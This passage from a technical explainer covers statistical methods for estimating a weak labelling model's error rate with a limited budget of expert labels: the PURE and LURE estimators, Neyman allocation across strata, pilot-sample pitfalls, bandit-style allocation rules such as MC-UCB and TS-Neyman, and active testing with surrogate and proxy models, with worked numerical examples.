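The first part estimates the contribution of the items not yet checked, and the second part is the exact contribution of those already checked. Given everything known before the draw, the average value of wₘLₘ is the sum, over all remaining items, of q, the chance of drawing the item, times the item's loss divided by Nq. The q cancels, leaving the total loss of the remaining items divided by N. Adding the second part gives the error rate of the whole pool, so each aₘ is an unbiased estimate by itself. PURE, the plain unbiased risk estimator, is the average of a₁ to a_M.

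This argument holds whatever the program did earlier, so the probabilities can depend in any way on the labels already bought. The program has to fix the probabilities before the draw, so they cannot depend on the new item's label.

PURE weights early labels more than late ones, even if the program draws every item with equal chance. With 500 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first label has a weight of about 1.05 and the last about 0.95. If the team labels the whole pool, the weights run from almost 2 down to almost 0, although a plain average would then be exactly right.

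LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, fixes this. It takes a weighted average of the same a₁ to a_M and gives more weight to the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues choose the weights so that a label's position in the sequence no longer matters on average. The result is

LURE = (1/M) × Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

A weighted average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased if the weights are fixed in advance, so LURE is unbiased, like PURE. If all draws are uniform, (N − m + 1)qₘ equals 1 and every vₘ is 1, which gives the plain average. LURE also equals the plain average when the team labels the whole pool, because N − M is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the draws, LURE never has a higher variance than PURE, and they recommend LURE in every case.

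### A case with four items

A pool of four items is small enough to check all of this by hand. The items have losses 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the true error rate is 0.25. The budget is two labels. The program correctly flags the first item as a suspected error, so on the first draw it selects that item with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. For the second draw, it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

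If the first draw finds the error, then N = 4, M = 2 and m = 1, so

v₁ = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.7) − 1) = 0.571

The second item has no loss, so LURE is 0.571/2 = 0.286. If the first draw picks a correct item, the second picks the faulty one with probability 0.7/0.9 = 0.778. When it does, v₂ = 1/(3 × 0.778) = 0.429, and LURE is 0.429/2 = 0.214. If both draws pick correct items, every estimate is zero.

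| Outcome | Probability | Unweighted | Weights wₘ only | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw finds the error | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Second draw finds the error | 0.233 | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.214 |
| Neither finds it | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over repeated sampling | | 0.467 | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The unweighted mean is nearly double the true value because the program is good at finding the error. The simple weights overcorrect because the second draw leaves out the item found on the first. PURE and LURE both average exactly 0.25, the true value. LURE is also much more precise than two random picks, which would give either 0 or 0.5 with equal chance. Its standard error is 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the random picks.

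### Quotas that depend on a pilot

Separating the known items from the remainder also helps a team that works in batches. The team uses a first batch of gold labels, called a pilot, to decide where the rest go. Both batches are random within each stratum, but pooling them introduces a bias because the number of labels in the second batch depends on the results of the first.

Suppose the supervisor errs on 40% of a large slice, and a team begins with a pilot of two labels from that slice. If neither label reveals an error, the team buys two more from the slice, and otherwise it buys eight more. The pooled error rate then averages 35.7% instead of 40%, because pilots without errors get more weight. They make up half of the final sample, while pilots with errors make up only a fifth.

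Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot items exactly and using the second batch only to estimate the accuracy of the items that the pilot did not touch. If a stratum has Nⱼ items, mⱼ of them in the pilot, and the pilot found X correct labels, the estimate is

(X + (Nⱼ − mⱼ) × accuracy in the second batch) / Nⱼ

This estimate is unbiased because the second batch is a random sample of the remaining items, however large the batch is. But the pilot labels have very little influence on it. In a stratum of 1,000 items, ten pilot labels together count for 1% of the estimate, even if they are a large share of the labels the team paid for.

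### Keeping every item within reach

Both LURE and PURE require that every unchecked item has some chance of selection on every draw. Checking only the 500 most suspicious items breaks this rule because every other item has a selection probability of 0, and no weights can correct for their absence from the sample.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt such a list. One is a softmax, which turns suspicion scores into probabilities by making each item's chance proportional to the exponential of its score. The other is to pick a random item some of the time and follow the list otherwise. Mixing in uniform draws also works with a program that already uses probabilities. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, replace the program's probability Q for each item with

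(1 − ε) × Q + ε/(number of unchecked items)

where ε is a small number such as 0.1. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can come very close. If an item scores 10 points below another, its chance is about 22,000 times smaller. The uniform share guarantees a minimum.

The program also has to save each item's selection probability when it draws the item. Without these probabilities, the team can't calculate the weights, even if it knows which items it checked.

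Finally, the model under test must not change in response to the labels. The weak supervisor meets this condition, because its labels were complete before the checks began. A student that the team trains on the corrected labels does not, since it may fit those items better than new ones. LURE removes the bias from picking items but not the bias from testing a model on its own training data. (Farquhar and colleagues found that the picking bias can even help when training neural networks, so a team may want weights for measuring and none for training.)

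### What small probabilities do to the variance

Giving every item a non-zero chance of selection is enough to remove the bias, but a very small chance can make the estimate unreliable. In the four-item case, suppose the program mistakenly gives a chance of 0.7 to one of the correct items and only 0.1 to the faulty one. LURE still averages 0.25, but it returns zero in 64% of runs and an error rate of 150% in about 2% of runs. Its standard error is 0.38, which is larger than under random sampling.

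The example pool shows the same problem at a realistic size. Suppose that on each of 500 draws, the program picks a random unchecked item from the whole pool with probability ε, and otherwise a random one from the flagged slice. With ε = 0.1, about 45 labels fall outside the slice and reveal two or three errors. Each error adds nearly 2 points to the estimated error rate because it represents many unchecked items. The standard error is about 3 points, compared with 1.2 for 500 purely random checks. In roughly one run in ten, the labels outside the slice reveal no errors, and the estimated accuracy is again close to 96%.

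With ε = 0.01, only four or five labels fall outside the slice. In about 80% of runs, none of them reveals an error, so the estimate is near 96%. In the others, a single outside error lowers the estimate by nearly 20 points, to about 76%. Almost no run comes near the true 91.5%, even though the average over all runs is exactly right. A team that sees 96% also has little warning, because the spread among its labels looks small when the sample contains no heavily weighted errors.

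Ashouritaklimi and colleagues give an upper limit on this variance. If every unchecked item has a chance of at least β/N on each draw, then for yes-or-no outcomes the variance of LURE is at most

(error rate)/(βM) × N/(N − M + 1)

(This version leaves out the predictions from another model that their own estimator adds.) In the example pool, the upper limit on the standard error is about 4 points for ε = 0.1 and 13 points for ε = 0.01. The actual standard errors are lower, at about 3 and 9 points, but precision still falls quickly as the uniform share shrinks.

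Farquhar and colleagues prove that in the best case, where the program could pick items with probability exactly proportional to their loss, LURE would equal the true error rate in every run. For a yes-or-no task, this would mean picking only items that the supervisor got wrong, which requires the answers the team is trying to buy. Items that the supervisor got right would never be picked, but this would cause no bias because their loss is zero.

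Random sampling and LURE are both unbiased, so *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that LURE is better only if its variance is lower. That depends on how well the program that chooses which items to label guesses which ones are hard. When Farquhar and colleagues tested LURE on a toy regression problem with 101 points, it removed the bias but had higher variance than the unweighted average, because the program chose its points poorly. On images of handwritten digits, where the program was better at finding hard items, LURE had the lowest variance of the estimates they compared.

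Liu and colleagues had less success testing language models on four benchmarks with a budget of 100 labels. Neither of the two versions of LURE that used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose questions beat random sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to questions on which the small model was confident but the larger one was not. These questions had a low chance of selection, so the few selected had very large weights. A slice discovery method can fail in the same way. If it overlooks a group of errors and the program gives that group almost no chance of selection, the accuracy estimate depends on whether the program happens to select one or two of its items. Liu and colleagues chose stratified sampling instead, where the weights depend only on the size of each stratum and the number of labels it receives.

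## Statistical theory: dividing the budget between slices

A stratified estimate is right on average however the labels are divided, provided every stratum gets some. The division still affects how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the truth and how many wrong labels the expert corrects, and a division that does well on one of these can do badly on the other.

### The variance of a stratified estimate

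If a stratum has an error rate of p, the rate measured on n random checks has variance p(1 − p)/n, as in any simple random sample. The team samples each stratum separately, so the variances add up. With W for a stratum's share of the pool, which is its weight in the estimate, the total is

variance = Σ W² × p(1 − p)/n

where the sum runs over the strata. The variance is the same for accuracy as for the error rate.

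Suppose the team divides 500 labels in proportion to size, with 50 in the slice and 450 in the rest of the example pool. The slice contributes 0.1² × 0.24/50 = 0.000048 to the variance, and the rest contributes 0.9² × 0.0475/450 = 0.0000855, so the standard error is 1.16 percentage points. The rest of the pool accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance, even though the supervisor rarely errs there, because it is nine times as large as the slice.

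To see where one more label helps most, write N for the number of items in a stratum and S for the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)). An extra label in a stratum that already has n labels reduces the variance in proportion to

(N × S)² / (n(n + 1))

With 50 labels in the slice and 450 elsewhere, an extra label helps about five times as much in the slice as outside it. Moving labels into the slice keeps helping until an extra label would help equally in either stratum, which happens when each stratum's number of labels is proportional to N × S. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. In the example, N × S is 490 for the slice and 1,961 for the rest, so the slice should get a fifth of the budget, or 100 labels.

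*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proves that a team that knows each stratum's standard deviation, S, can find the best whole-number split for any budget by assigning labels one at a time, each to the stratum where it most reduces the variance of the overall estimate. This is the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide House seats among the states. If the cost per label, c, differs between strata, the ideal number of labels in each is proportional to N × S/√c, where N is the number of items in the stratum. Flagged items that take four times as long to check should therefore get half as many labels, relative to other strata, as they would if all items took equally long.

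Neyman allocation is never worse than dividing the labels in proportion to stratum size. *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* (Carpentier and Munos, 2011) shows that the reduction in the estimate's variance, multiplied by the number of labels, equals the size-weighted variance of the strata's standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.22 and the estimate's variance falls by about 10%, so a team that divided its labels by size would need 555 to match 500 allocated by Neyman's rule.

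### Three aims and three rules

A team that only wants to correct labels doesn't need this allocation theory. It should check the items most likely to be wrong until none are left, because spending a gold label on the slice instead of the rest of the pool finds 0.35 more errors on average.

An accuracy estimate that uses LURE, where a program picks items one at a time and reweights them, needs a different rule. If the program draws item i with probability qᵢ, the item contributes its loss divided by Nqᵢ, where N is now the size of the whole pool. Because a loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, the variance of a draw depends on q only through the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over all items. That sum is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

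Stratified estimation uses √(p(1 − p)) instead. A stratum in which every label is wrong shows why they differ. Its stratified estimate is exactly 100% after one check, and more checks would not change it. A LURE estimate still varies from run to run, because it depends on how many of those items the program draws.

The table shows how many of the 500 labels each rule would assign to the 1,000-item slice. The other 9,000 items have an error rate of 5% in both columns, and the LURE figures are averages.

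| Aim | How often to check an item | Slice with 40% errors | Slice with 90% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as many labels as possible | Highest p first | 500 | 500 |
| Estimate accuracy with LURE | In proportion to √p | 120 | 160 |
| Estimate accuracy from strata | In proportion to √(p(1 − p)) | 100 | 66 |

Estimating the error rate to a given precision takes as many labels in a slice with 90% errors as in one with 10%, since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both. The 90% slice is the best in the pool for repairs, and each check there fixes more than twice as many wrong labels on average as a check in the slice with 40% errors, but Neyman allocation gives it fewer labels. An analyst who wants only a precise estimate would check 66 items in the 90% slice and leave about 840 wrong labels in place.

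*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a variance formula that also leads to the √p rule. A language-model judge rates every item, and people rate a sample. Leaving some items without a human rating adds to the variance, and an item with sampling probability π adds an amount proportional to (1/π − 1) times the squared difference between the two ratings. For a yes-or-no label, that squared difference is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the judge's error rate, p.

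Kim's worked example has 1,000 items in two equal groups. The judge's ratings account for 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. The cheapest design that reaches the target precision takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. Taking 150 ratings from the first and 45 from the second gives the same precision but costs twice as much. The savings over using one sampling rate for all items are small, though. They reach 12.9% when the judge is far better on one group than on the other, and barely exceed 2% when the gap is moderate.

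The aims conflict only because the team knows the error rate for a group but not which items are wrong. The 450 errors outside the slice are spread over 9,000 items, so looking for them is a poor way to make repairs, but any estimate of overall accuracy has to account for them. If the team had a list of the 850 wrong labels in the example pool, every p would be 1 or 0, and repair and the √p rule would both pick only listed items. This is the best case for LURE, where every run returns the exact error rate.

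### Repairs against precision

The next table applies the variance formula to several ways of spending 500 labels on the example pool. An expected repair is a wrong label that the expert is expected to find and correct.

| Labels in the slice / outside | Expected repairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random from the whole pool | 42.5 | 1.25 |
| 50 / 450 | 42.5 | 1.16 |
| 100 / 400 (Neyman) | 60 | 1.10 |
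| 250 / 250 | 112.5 | 1.28 |
| 400 / 100 | 165 | 1.98 |
| 500 / 0 | 200 | No valid overall estimate |

These figures ignore the finite-pool correction, which accounts for checked items no longer being uncertain. The correction would lower the standard errors by 0.02 to 0.03 points. It subtracts the same amount from the variance of every stratified split, so it doesn't change which of them is best.

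The even split repairs 2.6 times as many errors as random sampling, and its overall estimate is almost as precise, equivalent to one from 476 random checks. The loss of precision is small because the standard error changes slowly near its minimum. Going from 100 slice labels to 250 adds 52.5 repairs and raises the standard error by 0.18 points. The next 150 labels add another 52.5 repairs but raise it by 0.70 points, which leaves the estimate only as good as one from about 200 random checks. The last 100 labels outside the slice contribute the most to the estimate's precision, and moving them into the slice adds only 35 repairs.

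An even split also limits the loss of precision if the team has the error rates wrong. For experiments with a treated group and a control group, Zhao (2023) proved in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* that dividing people equally is the best fixed choice for someone who knows nothing about the two standard deviations. The variance is then at most twice the lowest possible, and reaches that limit only when one group has no variation. The same algebra covers two strata of different sizes, with N × S in place of the standard deviation. In the example, the even split's variance is 36% above the lowest possible. The limit rises with more strata, and an even split among twenty topics could in the worst case give twenty times the lowest possible variance.

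An even split loses more precision if the suspected slice is a false alarm. If the flagged items have a 5% error rate, like the rest, the expert repairs 25 labels either way, but the standard error of the overall estimate is 1.25 points with an even split and 0.97 with random sampling. The even split therefore loses as much precision as discarding almost 200 of the 500 labels from a random sample. This is a good reason to confirm a slice with 20 fresh checks before giving it half the budget.

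### How a small pilot starves a quiet stratum

Neyman's formula requires the error rates, which the team is buying gold labels to learn. The obvious approach is to label a small pilot sample, estimate the rates from it and put them into the formula. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule.

Suppose the pilot has 10 random items from the slice and 10 from the rest. If the error rate outside the slice is 5%, the ten checks there find no error 60% of the time. When that happens, the measured standard deviation outside the slice is zero, and the formula assigns all 480 remaining labels to the slice. The measured accuracy of the other 9,000 items stays at 100%, and the team reports an overall accuracy of about 96% instead of 91.5%, with a misleadingly small standard error.

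A stratum with few errors is the most likely to be left short of labels in this way, and it may hold most of the pool. If the pilot finds no errors there, the team sends no more labels that could correct the mistake. Finding too many errors does less harm, because the team then sends more labels to the stratum and the measured rate comes down, provided the rule keeps updating. A larger pilot helps, but less when errors are rare. With 50 checks outside the slice, the chance of seeing no errors falls to 8%, but in a stratum with a 1% error rate it would still be about 60%.

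Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that when the pilot is small, the plug-in rule can be less precise than an even split, however large the main sample is. This happens when the groups have similar standard deviations, because the possible gain is then small and noise in the pilot outweighs it. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the even split is more precise whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. It also happens when outcomes have high kurtosis, which means that much of their variance comes from rare extreme values. Rare errors are a severe case, since a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 5% of the time has a kurtosis of 18, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

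Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated experiments modelled on four published field studies. With a pilot of 30 people, the plug-in rule's average loss was infinite in six of nine set-ups, because in some runs it assigned nobody to one group. In the other three, its average loss reached 72% extra variance. Dividing people evenly never added more than 5.59% to the variance.

Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which uses the pilot to compute a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. In the pilot described above, finding no errors in 10 checks outside the slice is compatible with an error rate of up to 31% (using exact 95% intervals). The interval for the standard deviation there runs from 0 to 0.46, with a midpoint of 0.23, close to the true value of 0.22. If the slice showed 4 errors in 10, its interval would run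 from 0.33 to 0.50, with a midpoint of 0.41. After weighting these midpoints by group size, the formula assigns about 80 of the remaining 480 labels to the slice, whereas the plug-in rule would assign all 480.

For a total of n observations, Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3), which is 63 out of 500. Zhao suggests about √n for a two-stage experiment, or 22 out of 500. The two use different measures of loss, and neither figure comes from data with rare errors. If half the pilot labels fall outside the slice and the error rate there is 5%, a 22-label pilot has a 57% chance of finding no errors there, and a 63-label pilot has about a 20% chance.

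Some methods avoid the problem by setting a floor on the estimated variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) replaces any estimated variance below a small constant with that constant, and gives every stratum a minimum number of labels. The constant can't be too close to zero, or a stratum with a low variance estimate would still get only the minimum.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) sets the quotas without a pilot, using an automatic judge's own probabilities. If the judge gives a yes-or-no item a probability s, the rule takes s(1 − s) as the variance of the human answer, and each stratum gets at least two labels. A badly calibrated judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The gains depended on the pool and the judge, and in some cases the rule gave too few labels to a stratum that still contributed a lot of uncertainty. If a weak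 supervisor is confidently wrong on a slice, its stated uncertainty is lowest there, so the rule would send few labels to the items that most need them.

### Upper confidence bounds

If the expert can label items one at a time or in small batches, the team doesn't have to rely on the pilot alone to divide the budget. It can treat the division as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown rewards. In the ordinary version, which Neufeld, György and colleagues (2014) review in *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation*, the aim is to maximize the total reward. Repair fits this version exactly, with the strata as the options and a reward of 1 for each corrected label. A good bandit algorithm tries each stratum a few times and then concentrates on the one with the highest error rate.

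Regret in that setting is the payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. In the example pool, the best option yields 200 repairs, so an even split has a regret of 87.5 repairs. When the aim is measurement, regret is the amount by which a rule's expected squared error exceeds that of the ideal allocation made with known standard deviations. In the example, the ideal is Neyman's allocation of 100 and 400 labels, which has a standard error of 1.10 points. A rule that minimises this regret can't neglect any stratum, because the overall average depends on all of them.

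Carpentier and Munos designed a rule for measurement called MC-UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It starts with two labels in every stratum. After that it computes, for each stratum,

W × (measured standard deviation + 2β/√n) / n

where n is the number of labels so far and β sets the size of a safety margin. It labels one more random item from the stratum with the highest value, updates the figures and repeats until the budget is gone. The division by n means that a stratum becomes less attractive as it fills up. The margin makes the rule act as if each standard deviation were as large as the data could plausibly allow. If a quiet stratum shows no errors in its first two labels, its measured standard deviation is zero, but its margin is not. As the other strata fill up, its value becomes the highest and it gets another label.

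Carpentier and Munos tested MC-UCB by simulating the price of a financial option, with 100,000 samples in five strata of equal weight. When the strata differed most, its regret was about 1/38 of the regret from dividing the samples equally. A rival rule that draws a fixed minimum number of samples from each stratum did only slightly worse, and Carpentier and Munos concede that the gap may reflect how they tuned MC-UCB.

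*Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling* (Carpentier, Munos and Antos, 2015) bounds the regret for any budget above a small minimum. The ideal squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the whole budget. When the budget is large relative to how unequal the strata are, the regret shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2), so a fourfold budget halves it relative to the ideal error. The guaranteed rate, whatever the distribution of outcomes and however unequal the strata, is n^(−7/6), and halving the relative regret would then take 64 times the budget. The analysis is difficult partly because the number of labels in a stratum depends on the results. The error in a stratum is then no longer exactly p(1 − p) divided by its number of labels, and the errors in different strata can be correlated. On a simpler measure of regret that ignores this complication, MC-UCB achieves n^(−4/3).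 *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) gives a matching lower bound, which means that, up to a logarithmic factor, no rule can do better on every problem.

These results describe how regret shrinks as the budget grows, but they guarantee very little at 500 labels. For normally distributed outcomes with variance 1 in two strata, the main term of the n^(−4/3) bound is then about 160 times the ideal squared error. The margin is also too large at this budget. For yes-or-no outcomes, Carpentier and colleagues set β to about √(5 ln n), or 5.6 for 500 labels. A stratum with 400 labels then has a margin of 0.56, although the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5. Because the margin exceeds the measured standard deviations, the split depends mostly on the sizes of the strata. In the example pool, the rule would put about 95 labels in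 the slice. If the slice were a false alarm, the rule would still put about 85 there, compared with an ideal of 50. A team with a few hundred labels would have to choose a smaller margin and test it by simulation.

MC-UCB's margin also wastes labels in a stratum where the supervisor makes no mistakes. The algorithm usually uses on the order of n^(2/3) labels there, compared with √n for the rule that makes a fixed minimum number of draws.

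Newer methods for language-model judges use the same idea. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes ROBIN-HOOD, a method that starts with equal numbers of judge scores, then allocates the rest by upper bounds on the variances. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) uses deliberately optimistic variance estimates to choose among judges with different prices.

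### Sampling the variances at random: TS-Neyman

TS-Neyman handles the same uncertainty without a margin. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess at each unknown quantity from the range the data allow and then acts as if the guesses were true. Morikawa and colleagues apply this to the variance of each stratum.

1. It takes at least two random labels from every stratum.
2. For each stratum it computes a probability distribution over the possible variances, based on the labels so far and a weak starting assumption.
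3. It draws one random variance from each distribution and calculates how much an extra label would reduce the variance of the estimate if the drawn values were correct. This is the gain formula behind Neyman allocation, (N × S)²/(n(n + 1)).
4. It labels an item from the stratum with the largest gain and returns to step 2.

A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so an occasional high draw leads to another check there. As labels accumulate, the distribution narrows and the draws stay close to the measured variance. The starting assumption keeps the estimated variance above zero when a pilot happens to find no errors. One of the settings that Morikawa and colleagues tried amounts to two extra observations with a variance of 0.25. If ten checks outside the slice find no errors, the distribution centres on a variance of about 0.045. The true variance is 0.0475, whereas the plug-in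 rule would use zero.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that as the number of labels grows without limit, the shares of labels given to each stratum converge to Neyman allocation, and the estimate becomes as precise as if the team had known the variances from the start. They give no guarantee for a fixed budget. The proof also assumes that every stratum has some variation, so it doesn't cover a stratum where the supervisor is always right.

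The evidence for small budgets is therefore experimental. Morikawa and colleagues built two artificial pools of 100,000 items, each with five strata ranging from 50,000 items down to 1,000. In one pool, the outcome is a yes-or-no error, and the error rate rises from 2% in the largest stratum to 35% in the smallest. They ran each method with budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels and divided its mean squared error by that of Neyman allocation with known variances, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. They also replayed the methods on CivilComments, a public dataset for detecting toxic language, where they trained a classifier and grouped the comments into five strata by its confidence. The classifier's error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the range of the ratio over all the budgets.

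| Method | Artificial yes-or-no errors | CivilComments replay |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal numbers per stratum | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then plug-in split | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in, one label at a time | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

The plug-in rules did worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew. In the replay, the error of the version that works one label at a time, measured relative to the ideal, rose from 1.8 with 100 labels to 33.6 with 2,000. Starvation would produce this pattern, because the ideal error keeps shrinking with more labels while the error from a neglected stratum stays the same. With 2,000 labels, this version put an average of 1,506 in the least confident group. The ideal number was 703, and TS-Neyman used 695.

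TS-Neyman's advantage over equal numbers is much smaller, at roughly 7% to 14% of the squared error in the replay. This is not far above the noise, since each mean squared error comes from 500 runs and has a random error of about 6%. The value of 0.90, below the ideal of 1, is almost certainly due to chance. Still, TS-Neyman had the lower error at all six budgets, and the plug-in rules did far too badly for noise to explain. Equal numbers are a reasonable choice for a team that would rather not update its plan after every label.

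Morikawa and colleagues also varied the size of the pilot. With two labels per stratum, the one-at-a-time plug-in rule had 1.7 times the ideal squared error for normally distributed outcomes and 3.0 times for uniformly distributed ones. With five, it was within 2% of the ideal. That result gives little reassurance to a team using yes-or-no checks, because five measurements on a continuous scale always show some spread, while five yes-or-no checks at an error rate of 5% show none 77% of the time.

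They recommend setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum, because a rule that aims for a precise average can leave a small group almost unchecked. In their artificial pool, the stratum with 35% errors holds only 1% of the items, so the rule would give it 12 of 500 labels even if the variances were known exactly. Those 12 checks would correct about 4 of the stratum's 350 wrong labels.

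## Replay experiments on choosing individual items to label

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same chance of a gold label. A program can instead set each item's chance separately, based on a guess about whether the item's weak label is wrong. Replay experiments compare such programs with random sampling. All the experiments described here score the estimate, usually by its squared error. None counts how many wrong labels the expert found and corrected, so they don't provide evidence about how well these programs help repair the labels.

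### A second model that predicts the errors

The estimated chance that a weak label is wrong usually comes from a surrogate, a second model that predicts each item's gold label. If the weak supervisor labels a comment harmless and the surrogate gives that label a probability of 70%, the estimated chance of an error is 30%. Kossen and colleagues built active testing around such a model in 2021. Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes had proposed an earlier version in 2018 for experts who vet noisy labels, a problem very close to this one. Kossen and colleagues point out that the earlier version introduced a substantial bias.

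1. For every unchecked item, subtract the surrogate's probability for the weak label from 1.
2. Raise very small values to a minimum, then divide by the total so that the chances add up to 1.
3. Draw an item, buy its gold label and record the chance it had.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the labels bought so far, if that is affordable, and return to step 1.

LURE then turns the results into an unbiased estimate. For other measures of loss, step 1 uses the loss that the surrogate's probabilities predict.

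Step 1 is a poor choice for estimating accuracy, even if the surrogate's probabilities are exactly right. It selects items in proportion to p, their chance of being wrong, but LURE's variance is lowest with √p. With p, the variance is no lower than with uniform random sampling. In the example pool, the first draws would go to the flagged slice 47% of the time, but the standard error would be about 1.25 points, the same as for random sampling. The √p rule would lower it to about 1.12. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use the root of the expected squared loss, which is √p for a yes-or-no outcome.

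Kossen and colleagues nevertheless found gains in estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The minimum in step 2 may explain part of these gains, because it moves some draws back to items that look safe. Their main results use cross-entropy, a loss that is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. To match the precision of random sampling, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on two image datasets and about half as many on a harder one with 100 classes.

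The weak supervisor's own stated confidence is the easiest surrogate to obtain. But a model that serves as its own surrogate never disagrees with its own answers, so it can only identify items it is unsure about. Kossen and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on 250 images of clothing, and it did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler model that takes less compute, which they retrained as labels came in. In a larger test, the tested model's own uncertainty underestimated its loss on some images by orders of magnitude, and a group of separately trained networks caught most of these mistakes. A group of five small networks also did better than one larger network. A surrogate therefore helps mainly by making different mistakes from the model under test, and it doesn't have to be more accurate.

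### Language models as surrogates

Retraining a language model after every label would take a great deal of compute, so *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* puts a few gold-labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, 50 for most tasks, and never updates the surrogate. The experiments use Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. These models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them. The pools hold between 2,200 and 10,000 texts, and the budgets go up to 400 labels. Across four datasets, four versions of the tested model and all budgets, the median error was 32% lower than with random sampling. For squared error, that is roughly the gain from labelling 590 random texts instead of 400.

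The gain depends heavily on which two models are paired. The ratios below come from the errors the paper lists after 400 labels. A ratio below 1 means active testing had a lower error than random sampling.

| Dataset | 7B tested, itself as surrogate | 7B tested, Gemma 4B | 7B tested, 70B | 70B tested, itself as surrogate | 70B tested, Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
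| Film reviews | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 3.43 | 1.33 |
| Subjective or objective | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Exam questions | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 1.40 | 1.03 |

The largest gains come from using the 70B model to test the 7B one. Few teams with a weak supervisor could do this, because a team with access to a much better model would have used it to label the pool. A model of similar quality from another developer is a more realistic choice. On financial news, film reviews and hate speech, Gemma's accuracy was within a point of the 7B model's, and using Gemma to test the 7B model still gave a lower error than using the 7B model to test itself.

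The worst result is the 70B model testing itself on film reviews, where the error was 3.4 times that of random sampling. Removing the items with the highest loss fixed the problem. The researchers checked the removed items and found wrong gold labels on 75% of the 45 worst and 67% of a larger set of 136. Both the tested model and the surrogate were confident and right on the mislabeled items, so those items had a very small chance of selection. When the program did select one, its wrong gold label produced a large loss, which also received a large weight.

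A group of real errors that the supervisor and the surrogate share would have the same effect. About 11 of the 45 removed items, and 45 of the 136, had correct gold labels and were real mistakes by the model. The filter therefore removed blind spots along with bad labels, and the recovery after filtering comes partly from leaving out the hard cases.

The experiments set the minimum chance of selection at a tenth of the chance under random sampling. If the surrogate shares the supervisor's mistakes on the flagged slice of the example pool, so that every flagged item has this minimum chance, only about 5 of 500 labels come from the slice, and the standard error rises from 1.25 points to about 3. An uninformative surrogate is much less harmful. Gemma 3 1B answered the exam questions at the level of guessing, and active testing with it as the surrogate did about as well as random sampling.

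Outside a replay, a team cannot see how large the error is, so the paper proposes estimating the squared error with a bootstrap, which resamples the weighted losses many times and uses the spread of the results. Intervals meant to contain the true squared error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time, and about 94% in most settings after the first 100 labels. These intervals do not cover the model's loss itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add that the method has no theoretical guarantee, because the resampling ignores how each draw depends on earlier ones. Resampling also can't reveal errors from a blind spot if the sample contains none.

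### Subtracting what a cheap model predicts

A cheap model can also improve the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues call their method prediction-powered active testing. It adds a proxy, a cheap model that labels the whole pool. Treating the proxy's labels as if they were correct gives every item a proxy loss, and the average proxy loss over the pool is known exactly without any gold labels. With L for an item's true loss, L̃ for its proxy loss and R̃ for the average proxy loss, the estimate is

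(1/M) × Σ vₘ(Lₘ − λ(L̃ₘ − R̃))

where M is the number of labels, the vₘ are LURE's weights, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Statisticians call such a quantity a control variate. If an unlucky sample contains too many items with a high proxy loss, it probably contains too many real errors as well, and the correction removes the excess. With the best λ, and if the selection chances stay the same, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and its proxy version. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 36%.

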